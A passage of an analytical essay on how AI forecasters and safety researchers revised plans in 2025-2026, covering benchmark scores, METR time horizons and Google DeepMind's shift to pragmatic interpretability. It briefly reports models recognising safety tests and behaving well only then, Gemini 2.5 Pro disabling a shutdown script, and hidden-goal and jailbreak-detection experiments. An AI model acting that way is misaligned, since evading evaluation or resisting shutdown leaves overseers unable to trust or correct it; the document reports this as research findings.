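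Luck explains little of the fall from 75.7% to 53%. Both tests used a hidden set of 100 puzzles, so an easy set would have helped both models. Even with fresh puzzles each time, the standard error of the difference would be about 6.6 points, less than a third of the gap. Regression to the mean also explains little of the fall. Typical systems that write a single chain of reasoning score at most about 30%, so the December score was some 46 points above them. With 4.3 points of noise, and assuming a spread of 15 points in the true deviations, regression would lower that score by 3 or 4 points, compared with the actual fall of nearly 23.

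At the medium setting, the released o3 also returned no answer to seven puzzles, which ARC Prize marked as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the different model and setup would have to account for at least 12 points, over half of the gap. Nobody can say how much was due to the model and how much to the computation, because ARC Prize never tested the December model under April's conditions. At the highest setting, the released o3 solved 82% of the puzzles it finished, but it finished only 37 and tended to finish the easier ones first.

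The FrontierMath gap, at about four standard errors, is also too large to be luck. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported it as a reason to scrutinise benchmarks. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, suggested that OpenAI might have used more computation, better supporting software or a different subset of the problems (180, against Epoch AI's 290). In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI acknowledged that OpenAI had commissioned and paid for the 300 core problems, and that Epoch AI had not explained the relationship clearly enough. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) later addressed errors in 42% of the problems, so none of the early percentages is exact.

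Companies don't routinely inflate their scores. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Epoch AI found that most developers' reported scores were close to the ones it measured itself. But a company launching a model has reason to report results from the setup that scores highest, and ordinary users will usually get weaker performance.

### The call to rethink research plans

Many people in AI safety reconsidered their work months before outside testers could try the model that OpenAI eventually released. *The Game Board has been Flipped*, posted on two discussion sites in late January 2025, listed seven developments as reasons for people to re-evaluate what they were doing. They included shorter timelines, reasoning models, the start of Donald Trump's second presidency, and plans for hundreds of billions of dollars of data centres. Another was that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had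 matched o1 at much lower cost and published most of its methods. According to the post, these developments had made many AI governance strategies obsolete, "and probably some technical safety strategies too".

It advised readers to heavily discount plans that needed several years of work, and to be able to explain how their current project could matter within the next few years. It favoured jobs at leading AI companies, on the grounds that companies would increasingly keep their best models to themselves. It also recommended using AI tools for safety research, communicating more with the public, and making new contacts in the Trump administration.

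The post's evidence for shorter timelines was mostly that people had changed their minds. Nearly everyone the author knew with longer timelines had shortened them to under five years, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most intellectual work, within three years. These opinions are far from independent, and the post acknowledged the risk of groupthink. It also noted that forecasting sites hadn't moved dramatically in recent months.

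Its argument about priorities did not require most readers to believe in short timelines. It said that even a 30% chance of AGI in under four years could make that scenario a top priority, because the scenario comes first and preparing for it often sacrifices little in the others. Let *a* be how much more a near-term project achieves than a slower one if timelines are short, and *b* how much less it achieves if they are long. At a 30% chance of short timelines, the near-term project is better when 0.3*a* > 0.7*b*, so *a* must be more than 2.3 times *b*. The invented comparison of monitoring with learning theory meets this condition, with *a* = 10 and *b* = 3.

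The argument is sound when *b* is small, but it makes o3 less important than the post's title suggests. Anyone who already put 30% on short timelines in November 2024 had the same reason to prefer near-term work then. The argument also leaves out the time lost in switching. With the yields used earlier for a researcher who needs a year to retrain, someone with four useful years left should be at least 56% sure of a trend break before switching.

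### Objections from readers

One commenter argued that the news should lengthen timelines, because investors would stop paying for the next leading model if DeepSeek could copy one and give it away. The commenter also thought that reasoning models were brute force, a way of making a model work on a problem for hours. Another reader replied that demand for AI would grow as it got cheaper. Revenue has supported the reply so far. Wiblin (2026) reports in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, to $30 billion, when fairly optimistic forecasters had expected $16 billion.

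A more technical objection was that DeepSeek's efficiency was close to the existing trend. One reader estimated that its model needed about a fifteenth of the computation that GPT-4o's methods would have needed. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei had said, a gain of about that size was expected. By this estimate, DeepSeek's result was impressive but barely counted as evidence of a break in the trend (a likelihood ratio close to 1).

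Others disputed the advice about where to work. One asked whether companies were keeping models to themselves for longer, since the trend so far looked flat or slightly downward. Another thought the previous year was evidence against joining a company, because openly available models had moved closer to the best private ones and safety researchers outside the companies were mostly better placed to do their work. A third told the author, "You're in an echo chamber." Someone replied that they had expected AI this capable for years and that their timelines had grown slightly longer since 2020, so o3 gave them no reason to change anything.

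### Why GPT-5 looked like a slowdown

GPT-5's name raised expectations that its scores didn't meet. In *GPT-5*, Wildeford recalled that GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been a large advance, and that the o3 demonstration had shocked people before an underwhelming release. But GPT-5 came out less than four months after o3, so users were comparing it with a much newer model than GPT-4. According to Wiblin, a story spread among journalists and academics that GPT-5 had failed and that progress had more or less stopped.

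METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates models' time horizons on software tasks. Its estimates were 41 minutes for o1, 1 hour 34 minutes for o3, and about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The horizon therefore more than tripled in the eight months after o1's full release in December 2024, doubling about every 140 days, compared with a long-run average of about 210 days.

Most of the extra speed came with o3. If o3's horizon had grown at the long-run rate until the day OpenAI released GPT-5, it would have reached 2 hours 17 minutes, exactly what METR measured for GPT-5. Such a close match is partly luck, since these estimates are very uncertain. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from later that year, METR's best estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR judged that model to be on trend as well.

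METR has since revised its tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps the original results under a separate label. On the revised tasks, o3's horizon is 2 hours 1 minute and GPT-5's is 3 hours 34 minutes, which implies a doubling time of 137 days between them. This suggests that progress stayed fast after o3, rather than returning to its old pace as the original results had suggested. Neither set of results shows progress slowing below the long-run rate.

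### How forecasters changed their timelines

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt explained why he had lengthened his timelines. He had thought reinforcement learning might bring 8-hour horizons by August, about three and a half times what METR measured. He cut his probability that AI would be able to fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. His probability for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%, partly because another year of steady progress made him more confident that it would continue.

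The larger change corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 against automation by 2029. He expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. They would have to double every 96 days to reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability by the start of 2028, and he thought full automation would probably take well over a year after that.

One reader asked whether Greenblatt was reacting too much to a single model. He replied on Redwood Research's blog that GPT-5 had mainly been an occasion to write up the year's evidence. Before its release, he had said the following few weeks would be a good time to reassess. This was close to a scheduled review, which guards against overreacting to headlines.

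In a December 2025 update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its timelines one to two years later. According to Wiblin, much of the change came from accounting for improvements getting harder to find as AI advances, which the group's first model had left out. Like Cotra's 2022 revision, the update owed much to better reasoning about evidence that was already available. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt still disagreed about the near future. Kokotajlo saw about a 35% chance that accelerating progress would make horizons double twice as fast as Greenblatt expected, while Greenblatt put the chance at 10% to 15%.

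At the start of 2025, the Metaculus forecast date for AGI was July 2031. About a year later, it was November 2033. Forecasters had several reasons for the change besides GPT-5. Models that had learned to reason about mathematics and code had not become reliable at booking flights or organising events. The philosopher Toby Ord also estimated that most of the gain from reasoning models came from longer thinking. Companies could hardly repeat that gain, because there were too few chips for every user's model to think another hundred times longer.

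### How each reaction looks now

The mood reversed within months. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop", but in December he described them as an alien tool that was shaking his profession. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, attributes the change mainly to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which could carry out long programming projects largely unaided. He had spent the winter preparing an explanation of why timelines were getting longer, which he later called possibly his worst-timed work.

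People who saw o3 as a sign of faster progress were largely right. Epoch AI's index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, rose two to three times as fast after the first reasoning model in September 2024 as before, and was still rising at that pace in mid-2026, though other ways of analysing the data give a smaller acceleration. The announced scores also previewed what ordinary users would get later. Within a year, OpenAI could match its most expensive ARC-AGI-1 result for $11 per puzzle, and by June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 87% on the revised FrontierMath (The Decoder, *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, 2026). But the sceptic Gary Marcus fairly noted in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* that the released model's ARC score was not much better than a university team's from the previous November.

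Progress continued after GPT-5, though many people had taken the model as a sign that it was over. Greenblatt's much smaller revision is harder to judge. Starting from GPT-5's horizon on the revised tasks, doubling every 170 days would have given a horizon of about 14 hours by early July 2026, and doubling every four months, the rate Wiblin gives, about 23 hours. At that time the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours, and METR no longer had tasks long enough to measure them properly. These rough figures don't show which rate was right, and the date Greenblatt was forecasting is still more than two years away.

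Longer thinking, one of the reasons for pessimism, turned out to be less of an obstacle than Ord's analysis had implied. Redwood Research found that a successful AI run still cost about 3% of what a person would charge for the same task, even as the tasks got longer. The worry that AI would struggle with messy work held up better. In mid-2026 an AI system was running a real café in Stockholm, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. After weighing all the evidence, Wiblin shortened his timelines by about a year.

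### What two switches would have cost

Imagine an alignment team that changed agenda in January 2025, when *The Game Board has been Flipped* appeared, and went back in August after GPT-5. The retraining example gives a rough idea of its losses. With the same invented yields (1 a year for the old agenda, and 2 or 0.5 for the new one), a year to retrain and six months to return, the totals over five years are:

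| Choice | Trend break is real | No trend break |
|---|---|---|
| Never switch | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Switch in January and stay | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Switch in January, return in August | 3.9 | 3.9 |

The team that switched twice spent seven months on retraining it never finished and six months getting back into its old work, so it lost about 1.1 years of output compared with a team that ignored both surprises. If the break was real, the team did 4.1 units worse than one that switched once and stayed, so most of that loss came from abandoning the new agenda five months before it would have started to produce results. If a real break also left only three useful years, the two switches used up more than a third of them.

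Whether o3 justified the first switch depends on how likely a team already thought a trend break was. In this example, decisive evidence is six months away and switching back takes another six, so the threshold for switching is a 67% probability of a break. A team that started at 10% would have needed o3's results to be 18 times as likely with a break as without one, which is a high bar for one company's demonstration, even on several benchmarks. A team that had already moved to 30% because of o1 would have needed them to be only 4.7 times as likely.

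By August the team had already spent seven months retraining, so the threshold for going back was different. Finishing would take five more months and leave four years of new work, worth 2 + 6*p*, where *p* is the probability of a real break. Going back would be worth 3.9, so the team should have done so only if *p* had fallen below about 32%.

If it had switched at exactly 67% and then treated the evidence of 2025 as Greenblatt did, with a ratio of 1.9 against, it would have dropped to 51%. That is too low to justify starting the switch but well above the level for reversing it. Dropping to 32% would have taken evidence more than twice as strong as his, and a model that METR placed on or above the long-run trend was not evidence that strong.

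## Google DeepMind's change of interpretability strategy

Unlike the imaginary team, which switched twice in reaction to single announcements, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team changed direction in 2025 only after more than a year of mostly disappointing results. Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network's internal workings, which consist of its parameters (the numbers learned in training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt). The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. In December 2025 it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up that goal in favour of safety problems on which it can test its progress.

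Neel Nanda, who runs the team, once reverse-engineered a small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) and found that it had learned an elegant algorithm based on Fourier transforms. He shared the hope that researchers could explain everything important in a large model the same way, and so show that it wasn't deceptive, because no unexplained part would remain that could contain deception. In July 2025 he told Wiblin, in an interview for the podcast 80,000 Hours, that he no longer expected such guarantees from interpretability or from anything else. He had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to seeing a high chance that it would be "a medium big deal".

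### What sparse autoencoders were meant to do

A network can represent many more concepts than it has neurons, because it spreads each concept over many of them. A single neuron may therefore respond to several unrelated things, and looking at neurons one by one explains little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to undo this mixing. It rewrites a list of activations *x* as a sum of entries from a long dictionary:

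$$x \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_n d_n$$

Here *b* is a constant. Each entry, or "latent", has a fixed pattern of activations *d* and a strength *f*, which is zero for nearly all latents on any given piece of text. Some of the team's SAEs had about 131,000 latents. Training rewards an SAE for reproducing *x* accurately and penalises it for using many latents. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find. They, or other AI models, look at the texts that activate a latent and guess what it stands for.

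The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, hoping for a readable translation of any activation. For the first six months, it measured progress by how accurately an SAE could reproduce activations with a given number of latents. The scores improved, and the method still worked on very large models, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE was useful. Better scores were therefore little evidence that SAEs would be useful (a likelihood ratio close to 1). In a short talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said he hadn't learned much in that time.

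Later work suggests the measure was a poor guide. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features the researchers knew. Three of them accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

### The tests that disappointed

The team then asked whether SAEs could do a useful job better than simpler tools. In the main test, reported in spring 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect from a model's activations that a user wanted something harmful, even when the user had added a "jailbreak", text designed to get past the model's refusals. They trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, which came from different sources and included new jailbreaks.

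The simpler tool was a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the activations with the weights fitted to labelled examples. It can pick up any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. The team expected that a detector limited to a few meaningful latents would avoid accidental patterns and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

The linear probe instead did better on the new prompts. Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one from the new set, it would score the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time. A detector using a single SAE latent couldn't fit the training examples. One using about 20 latents could, but it did worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Linear probes also did worse on new prompts when given an SAE's reconstruction instead of the original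 activations, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost relevant information.

SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. One latent seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless prompts turned out to contain questions. A detector could therefore have scored well without recognising harm. Fixing such flaws probably helped the linear probe too, so the comparison understates what SAEs contributed. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could uncover similar flaws.

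Smith and colleagues didn't think their result alone justified a change of direction, since SAEs might suit other tasks better. But other studies had found SAEs disappointing at other kinds of detection, at removing knowledge from a model and at steering its behaviour. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about Kantamneni and colleagues' study, promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong alternative. The researchers had wanted SAEs to outperform the alternatives, which makes their negative result more credible.

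Suppose a researcher thought SAEs had a 50% chance of transforming the field, and that each of these four disappointing results was twice as likely if SAEs wouldn't transform it as if they would. If the results were independent, they would lower that probability to 6%. But all four concerned the same kind of tool, and Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on two of the studies. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the four results would be equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and the probability would fall only to 25%.

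Both figures support doing less work on SAEs, but neither shows that SAEs are useless. The team's decision was consistent with this. It made SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool, and said it might return to this research if it found an especially promising direction or if someone made significant progress on SAEs' main problems. In December 2025, less than three weeks after announcing the wider change of strategy, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a large set of SAEs and related tools for other researchers.

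### Why the team changed its goal as well

When the team put SAEs aside, it could have looked for another method of full reverse-engineering. It gave three main reasons for changing that goal too.

One was that more capable models had made new questions testable. Researchers had worried for years that a model might recognise a safety test and behave well only for the test, but before 2025 they had seen little sign of it. Then Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on the company's existing tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on two prompts, roughly "this is a test" and "this is a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this one subtraction, despite all the work that had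 gone into them. (Subtracting the difference could itself have caused some of the bad behaviour. Google DeepMind doubts that it did, but says researchers should check.)

Ambitious work, both the team's own and other people's, had also been disappointing. SAEs still left large errors, and bigger ones kept finding concepts that smaller ones had missed. Networks also "self-repair", meaning that when a researcher disables one part, other parts compensate, so the experiment doesn't cleanly show what the disabled part did.

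The third reason was that most existing tools were poorly suited to the behaviour that now mattered most. They work best on a single pass through a network. A reasoning model makes thousands of passes, choosing each word partly at random and feeding it back in. An agent also reacts to the results of its actions.

None of these reasons depends much on a particular forecast of when AGI will arrive. The team thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within two to five years, which makes quick results more valuable. But it would want frequent feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, so a disappointing model like GPT-5 gave it no reason to return to its earlier strategy. It now considers the usefulness of the new approach a stronger reason than any of the original three.

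The move was also fairly easy. The same people kept working together and still needed their skills in handling a model's internals and testing explanations of its behaviour, so they probably faced a smaller pivot penalty than researchers who move to an unfamiliar subject.

### Rules against drifting and against switching too often

Google DeepMind's new approach includes rules to keep the team from starting another long project without noticing, or from dropping every new idea at the first setback. Either mistake is easy to make after abandoning a long project.

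Each focused project starts from a "North Star", a goal that would help AGI go well but that researchers usually can't study directly yet, such as finding hidden goals in powerful future systems. It also needs a "proxy task", something measurable on present models that tracks the North Star. For hidden goals, one group of researchers can train a model to have a secret goal and see whether another group can find it. The team considers a proxy good if success on it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the North Star. The North Star usually stays much the same during a project, but researchers change the proxy task if it stops being informative.

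Anthropic ran this hidden-goal exercise with several teams of researchers, some of which had SAEs. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that a team with SAEs won, and that its one member in New York finished before colleagues on the Pacific coast had started work. This is among the best results for SAEs. But the researchers could also search documents that included some used to train the secret goal into the model. Google DeepMind doubts that some of the winning methods would work in a real case. A proxy task can mislead in other ways too. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to thoughts like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test but miss a careful liar.

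Researchers can also start from curiosity, without a proxy task, but they first set a time limit, which the team aims to keep to two weeks. At the end, they look for a proxy task that could confirm what they think they have found, ideally with someone from outside the project. If they can't find one, they move on or allow themselves a single extension of fixed length. They can also drop a method and try another on the same problem.

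Whether two weeks is long enough depends on how soon good ideas show promise. Suppose one idea in ten is good. In six months a researcher can try 13 ideas for two weeks each or three ideas for two months each. If a good idea shows promise within two months 90% of the time, the slower researcher will recognise 0.27 good ideas on average. The faster one will recognise 0.65 if good ideas show promise within two weeks half the time, but fewer than 0.27 if they do so less than about 21% of the time. (This ignores the time needed to follow up a success.)

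Lindsey's team is a partial counterexample. It began one project with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is, and worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a pattern of activations that seemed to represent the character. The team then asked whether strengthening the pattern would make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind accepts that starting with a proxy task might not have worked, but thinks Lindsey's team can relax the rules because it has unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

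Another rule is to try the easiest method first. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions to finish its mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. When the researchers told the model that the shutdown took priority, it always complied, so they didn't need to look inside the network.

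The team also listed the beliefs its strategy depends on, so that readers who disagree can tell which parts don't apply to them. The main ones are that making AGI go well is the priority and that work should be useful within about ten years. The team also assumes that the first dangerous systems will resemble present language models. Evidence against that assumption would be a better reason to reconsider the strategy than another surprising benchmark score, because it would weaken the link between today's proxy tasks and those systems.

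### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger can show a programmer at once that several assumptions were wrong, including some they hadn't realised they were making. Gao also argued that future AI will probably look very different from current models, and that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

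He disputed the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can replace a network's activations with the ones their explanation predicts and measure how much performance falls. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so there is plenty of room for measurable progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple language behaviour with a circuit (a set of connected parts) of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total. Gao's group has explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons.

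That is a large improvement, but Gao's group trained new, small models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 work explained an existing model. Gao expects the techniques to extend to existing models. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cautions that a circuit that reproduces a behaviour is generally not the only one that could, so finding it doesn't prove that the model works that way. The team's experience with SAEs is also a reason to be wary of scores that measure only the quality of an explanation. Gao's tests are harder to pass than a test of accurate reconstruction, but Google DeepMind wants ambitious work to succeed on practical tasks as well.

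One commenter on Gao's post thought full understanding was unattainable, because networks absorb more of the world's detail than a person can hold in mind, and being certain about even one answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter also couldn't see how aiming only for a good approximate answer differed from the pragmatic approach. Another reader raised what seems to me the best argument for the ambitious approach. If developers use a detector to decide which models to keep, they favour models whose bad behaviour the detector misses. A deeper understanding might let them correct the cause instead, and might be harder to fool.

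Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected to how the DeepMind team chooses its work. In a comment on its announcement, he argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Rohin Shah, who leads DeepMind's AGI safety team, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Newton and Darwin are weak evidence for Ngo's view because people remember them because they succeeded, and a fair test would also count the curious researchers who found nothing. Ngo later clarified that most of his criticism was of other parts of AI safety, which he considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability.

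The two camps disagree less about what the field should do than these arguments suggest. The DeepMind team wants some researchers to keep pursuing basic science, and says only that the next interpretability researcher will probably do more good with a pragmatic project. The commenter who thought full understanding was impossible still wanted the field's mix of projects to include most of the ambitious ones.

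### Results from 2026

The team's most surprising result since the change did not involve studying activations. For *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), the team took versions of two Gemini models that had completed only the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and gave them supervised fine-tuning, which is training on examples of good responses. It then compared them with the released versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning. The two sets of models behaved very similarly on tests of misalignment, harmful answers and cheating at programming tasks. The team had expected the stages after supervised fine-tuning to matter more, and now plans to focus some of its safety work on that stage.

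The obvious next step was to remove bad examples from the fine-tuning data. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) reports that this often works surprisingly poorly, and examines seven possible reasons. The tests thus quickly showed the team that an attractive plan needed more work, which SAE reconstruction scores had failed to do in 2024. However, the first result may not apply to other companies' models, as the team itself warned. One reader suggested that Google's reinforcement learning might simply be bad at teaching safety.

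Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that by July, DeepMind's wider AGI safety team was focusing more on getting its methods into production.

Research aimed at understanding models has also led to a discovery, reported in Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). The paper borrows the idea from neuroscience that people can describe and deliberately use only a small part of what goes on in their brains. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations that a language model could put into words, and found a small, changing set of unspoken words for the concepts the model was reasoning with at that moment. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, explains that what the technique picks out only approximates the model's actual "cognitive space". The discovery supports Ngo's case for curiosity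 more than Gao's case for complete explanations, because it gives a partial view of a large model. It also led Nanda and others to build a benchmark of 3,356 questions to measure how well different tools can read these hidden concepts.

We don't yet know whether any of this makes AI safer. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats pragmatic and ambitious interpretability as two of six approaches. They write that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss.

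Some of the evidence against SAEs has since weakened. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) revisits the study that had found them poor at steering, one of the four disappointing results, and attributes much of the problem to inaccurate labels, the descriptions researchers used to choose latents. With better labels, SAEs matched a strong fine-tuning method, though the paper adds that they are no panacea. In the calculation with four independent results, removing this one would raise the probability that SAEs transform the field from 6% to 11%. The team had said it might return to SAEs if there were significant progress on their main problems. Better labels make the existing latents more useful, but they can't restore information that an SAE has discarded.

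## The February 2026 time-horizon measurement of Claude Opus 4.6

Six weeks after Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its new strategy, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report on biological anchors, published her forecasts for AI in 2026. She expected the best model's time horizon on METR's software tasks to reach about 24 hours by the end of December. In February, with ten months left, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about half that, and Cotra decided that her forecast was much too low. She was probably right, but the measurement was too imprecise to be strong evidence of that by itself.

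### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. METR collects tasks, mostly in software and AI research, and pays skilled professionals to attempt them. The typical time of the successful attempts (their geometric mean) counts as the length of the task. An AI agent then tries each task several times, usually six. Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a curve to the results:

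$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the length of the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. The curve also gives the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time.

METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours for 50% success and 1 hour 10 minutes for 80% success, which implies that β is about 0.6. The curve is very flat, so doubling the length of a task from 12 to 24 hours lowers the predicted success rate only from 50% to 40%. Small errors in success rates therefore cause large errors in the horizon. If Opus 4.6 had succeeded at 55% of 12-hour tasks instead of 50%, its 50% horizon would have been nearly 17 hours with the same slope.

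A post on METR's website by one of the paper's main authors lists ways in which people misread the figures. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works alone for 12 hours, since models usually finish much faster than people do. It also doesn't mean that people can hand over every shorter task, because some work is worth automating only at 98% reliability or better. Horizons also vary by kind of work. They are similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen.

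METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, because they are self-contained and a program can usually grade them. AI companies train their models on automatically graded tasks, so models may do better on METR's tests than on ordinary work.

The human times are another weak point. The updated task set that METR used for Opus 4.6 had 19 tasks longer than eight hours. People had completed only five, and METR estimated the length of the other 14. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons with the uncertainty in human times included. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3, and counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. This makes sense because an error that doubles the length of every task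 doubles every horizon without changing their growth rate.

METR's data are therefore much better at showing how fast horizons grow than at showing where one model stands. (ErnestScribbler could not test one possible exception, which is that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people.)

### A forecast for December that looked wrong by March

When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January, the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Horizons had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. She rounded this to two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours by December, and raised her median to 24 because growth might have sped up recently. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

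Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. On 20 February, METR estimated the new model's time horizon at 14.5 hours. On 3 March, it corrected a bug in its modelling and lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because Opus 4.6 could already do most of METR's tasks, and few of the remaining ones were long enough to show where it would start to fail.

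People reacted strongly despite the wide interval. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said the mood went "from feverish to panicked" because the result seemed to show the trend speeding up. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), published on 5 March, said the longest horizon would probably be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could still measure it.

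### How much the measurement could show

To get a likelihood ratio for Bayes' rule, suppose that horizons either still double every seven months or now double every three and a half. Starting from 5 hours in late November, the slower trend predicts 6.4 hours for a model released two and a half months later, and the faster trend predicts 8.2.

The measured 12 hours was higher than both. It is convenient to count in doublings, and on that scale it was 0.91 doublings above the slower prediction and 0.55 above the faster one. The 95% interval spans about 3.6 doublings. For a bell curve that is about 3.9 standard deviations, so the noise (σ) is about 0.93 doublings. The likelihood ratio in favour of the faster trend is then

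$$\exp\left(\frac{0.91^2-0.55^2}{2\times 0.93^2}\right) \approx 1.35$$

Someone who gave the two trends equal odds should have raised their probability for the faster one from 50% to 57%, and someone who started at 10% should have raised it to 13%.

The ratio is small because, after two and a half months, the two trends' predictions differ by only 0.36 doublings, well under half the noise. After a year they would differ by 1.7 doublings, and a result exactly on the faster trend, with the same noise, would give a ratio of about 5.5.

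This calculation makes several approximations, but correcting them would not make the measurement strong evidence. It treats the interval as symmetric, but the interval extends much further above 12 hours than below. Using only the lower half would put the noise at 0.6 doublings and the ratio at about 2. The calculation also treats the 5-hour starting point as exact, though METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20, and it assumes that every new model falls exactly on its trend. Allowing for either would bring the ratio closer to 1. On the other hand, METR tested both models on many of the same tasks, so some of the errors in the two estimates would cancel.

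The Opus 4.6 result was also more striking than the one for GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released the same month. METR estimated GPT-5.3-Codex's time horizon at 6.5 hours, almost exactly what the slower trend predicted.

### Cotra's other reasons

Cotra wrote that she didn't take the 12-hour figure literally. She gave more weight to the 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time.

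This comes from the same test as the wide interval, so it can't count as a second piece of evidence. It also doesn't settle how long the horizon is. The model failed five of the 19 tasks every time and solved ten of them between one and five times out of six, so its average success rate was between 30% and 65%. That fits a horizon of 12 hours, but it would also fit one of 5.3 hours, the bottom of METR's interval, because on the same curve a model with that horizon would succeed at a 12-hour task 38% of the time.

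Better evidence came from outside METR's tests. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler and had ported a large video game, projects that would take a person weeks or months. The results had flaws but were better than most people had expected. Cotra thought agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on software tasks with such precise specifications. People hear about projects like these because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often an agent would fail. Still, a model limited to around 5 hours on every kind of software task would be unlikely to finish any of them.

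Her remaining reason had nothing to do with Opus 4.6. She had extrapolated from the wrong years. In footnotes to her post, she worked out what each choice of years would have implied in January, starting from 5 hours:

| Years used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | about 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 118 days | about 43 hours |
| 2025 only | about 3.5 months | about 54 hours |

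Cotra had taken the 2024–2025 trend fairly seriously, yet even her 80th percentile was below an extrapolation of it. The 2025 trend mostly didn't affect her forecast, because the rule she remembered was "two doublings a year". She had also counted growth from the start of January instead of from late November, when Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which left out a month of growth. She concluded that she would probably have done better by extrapolating from the previous year alone.

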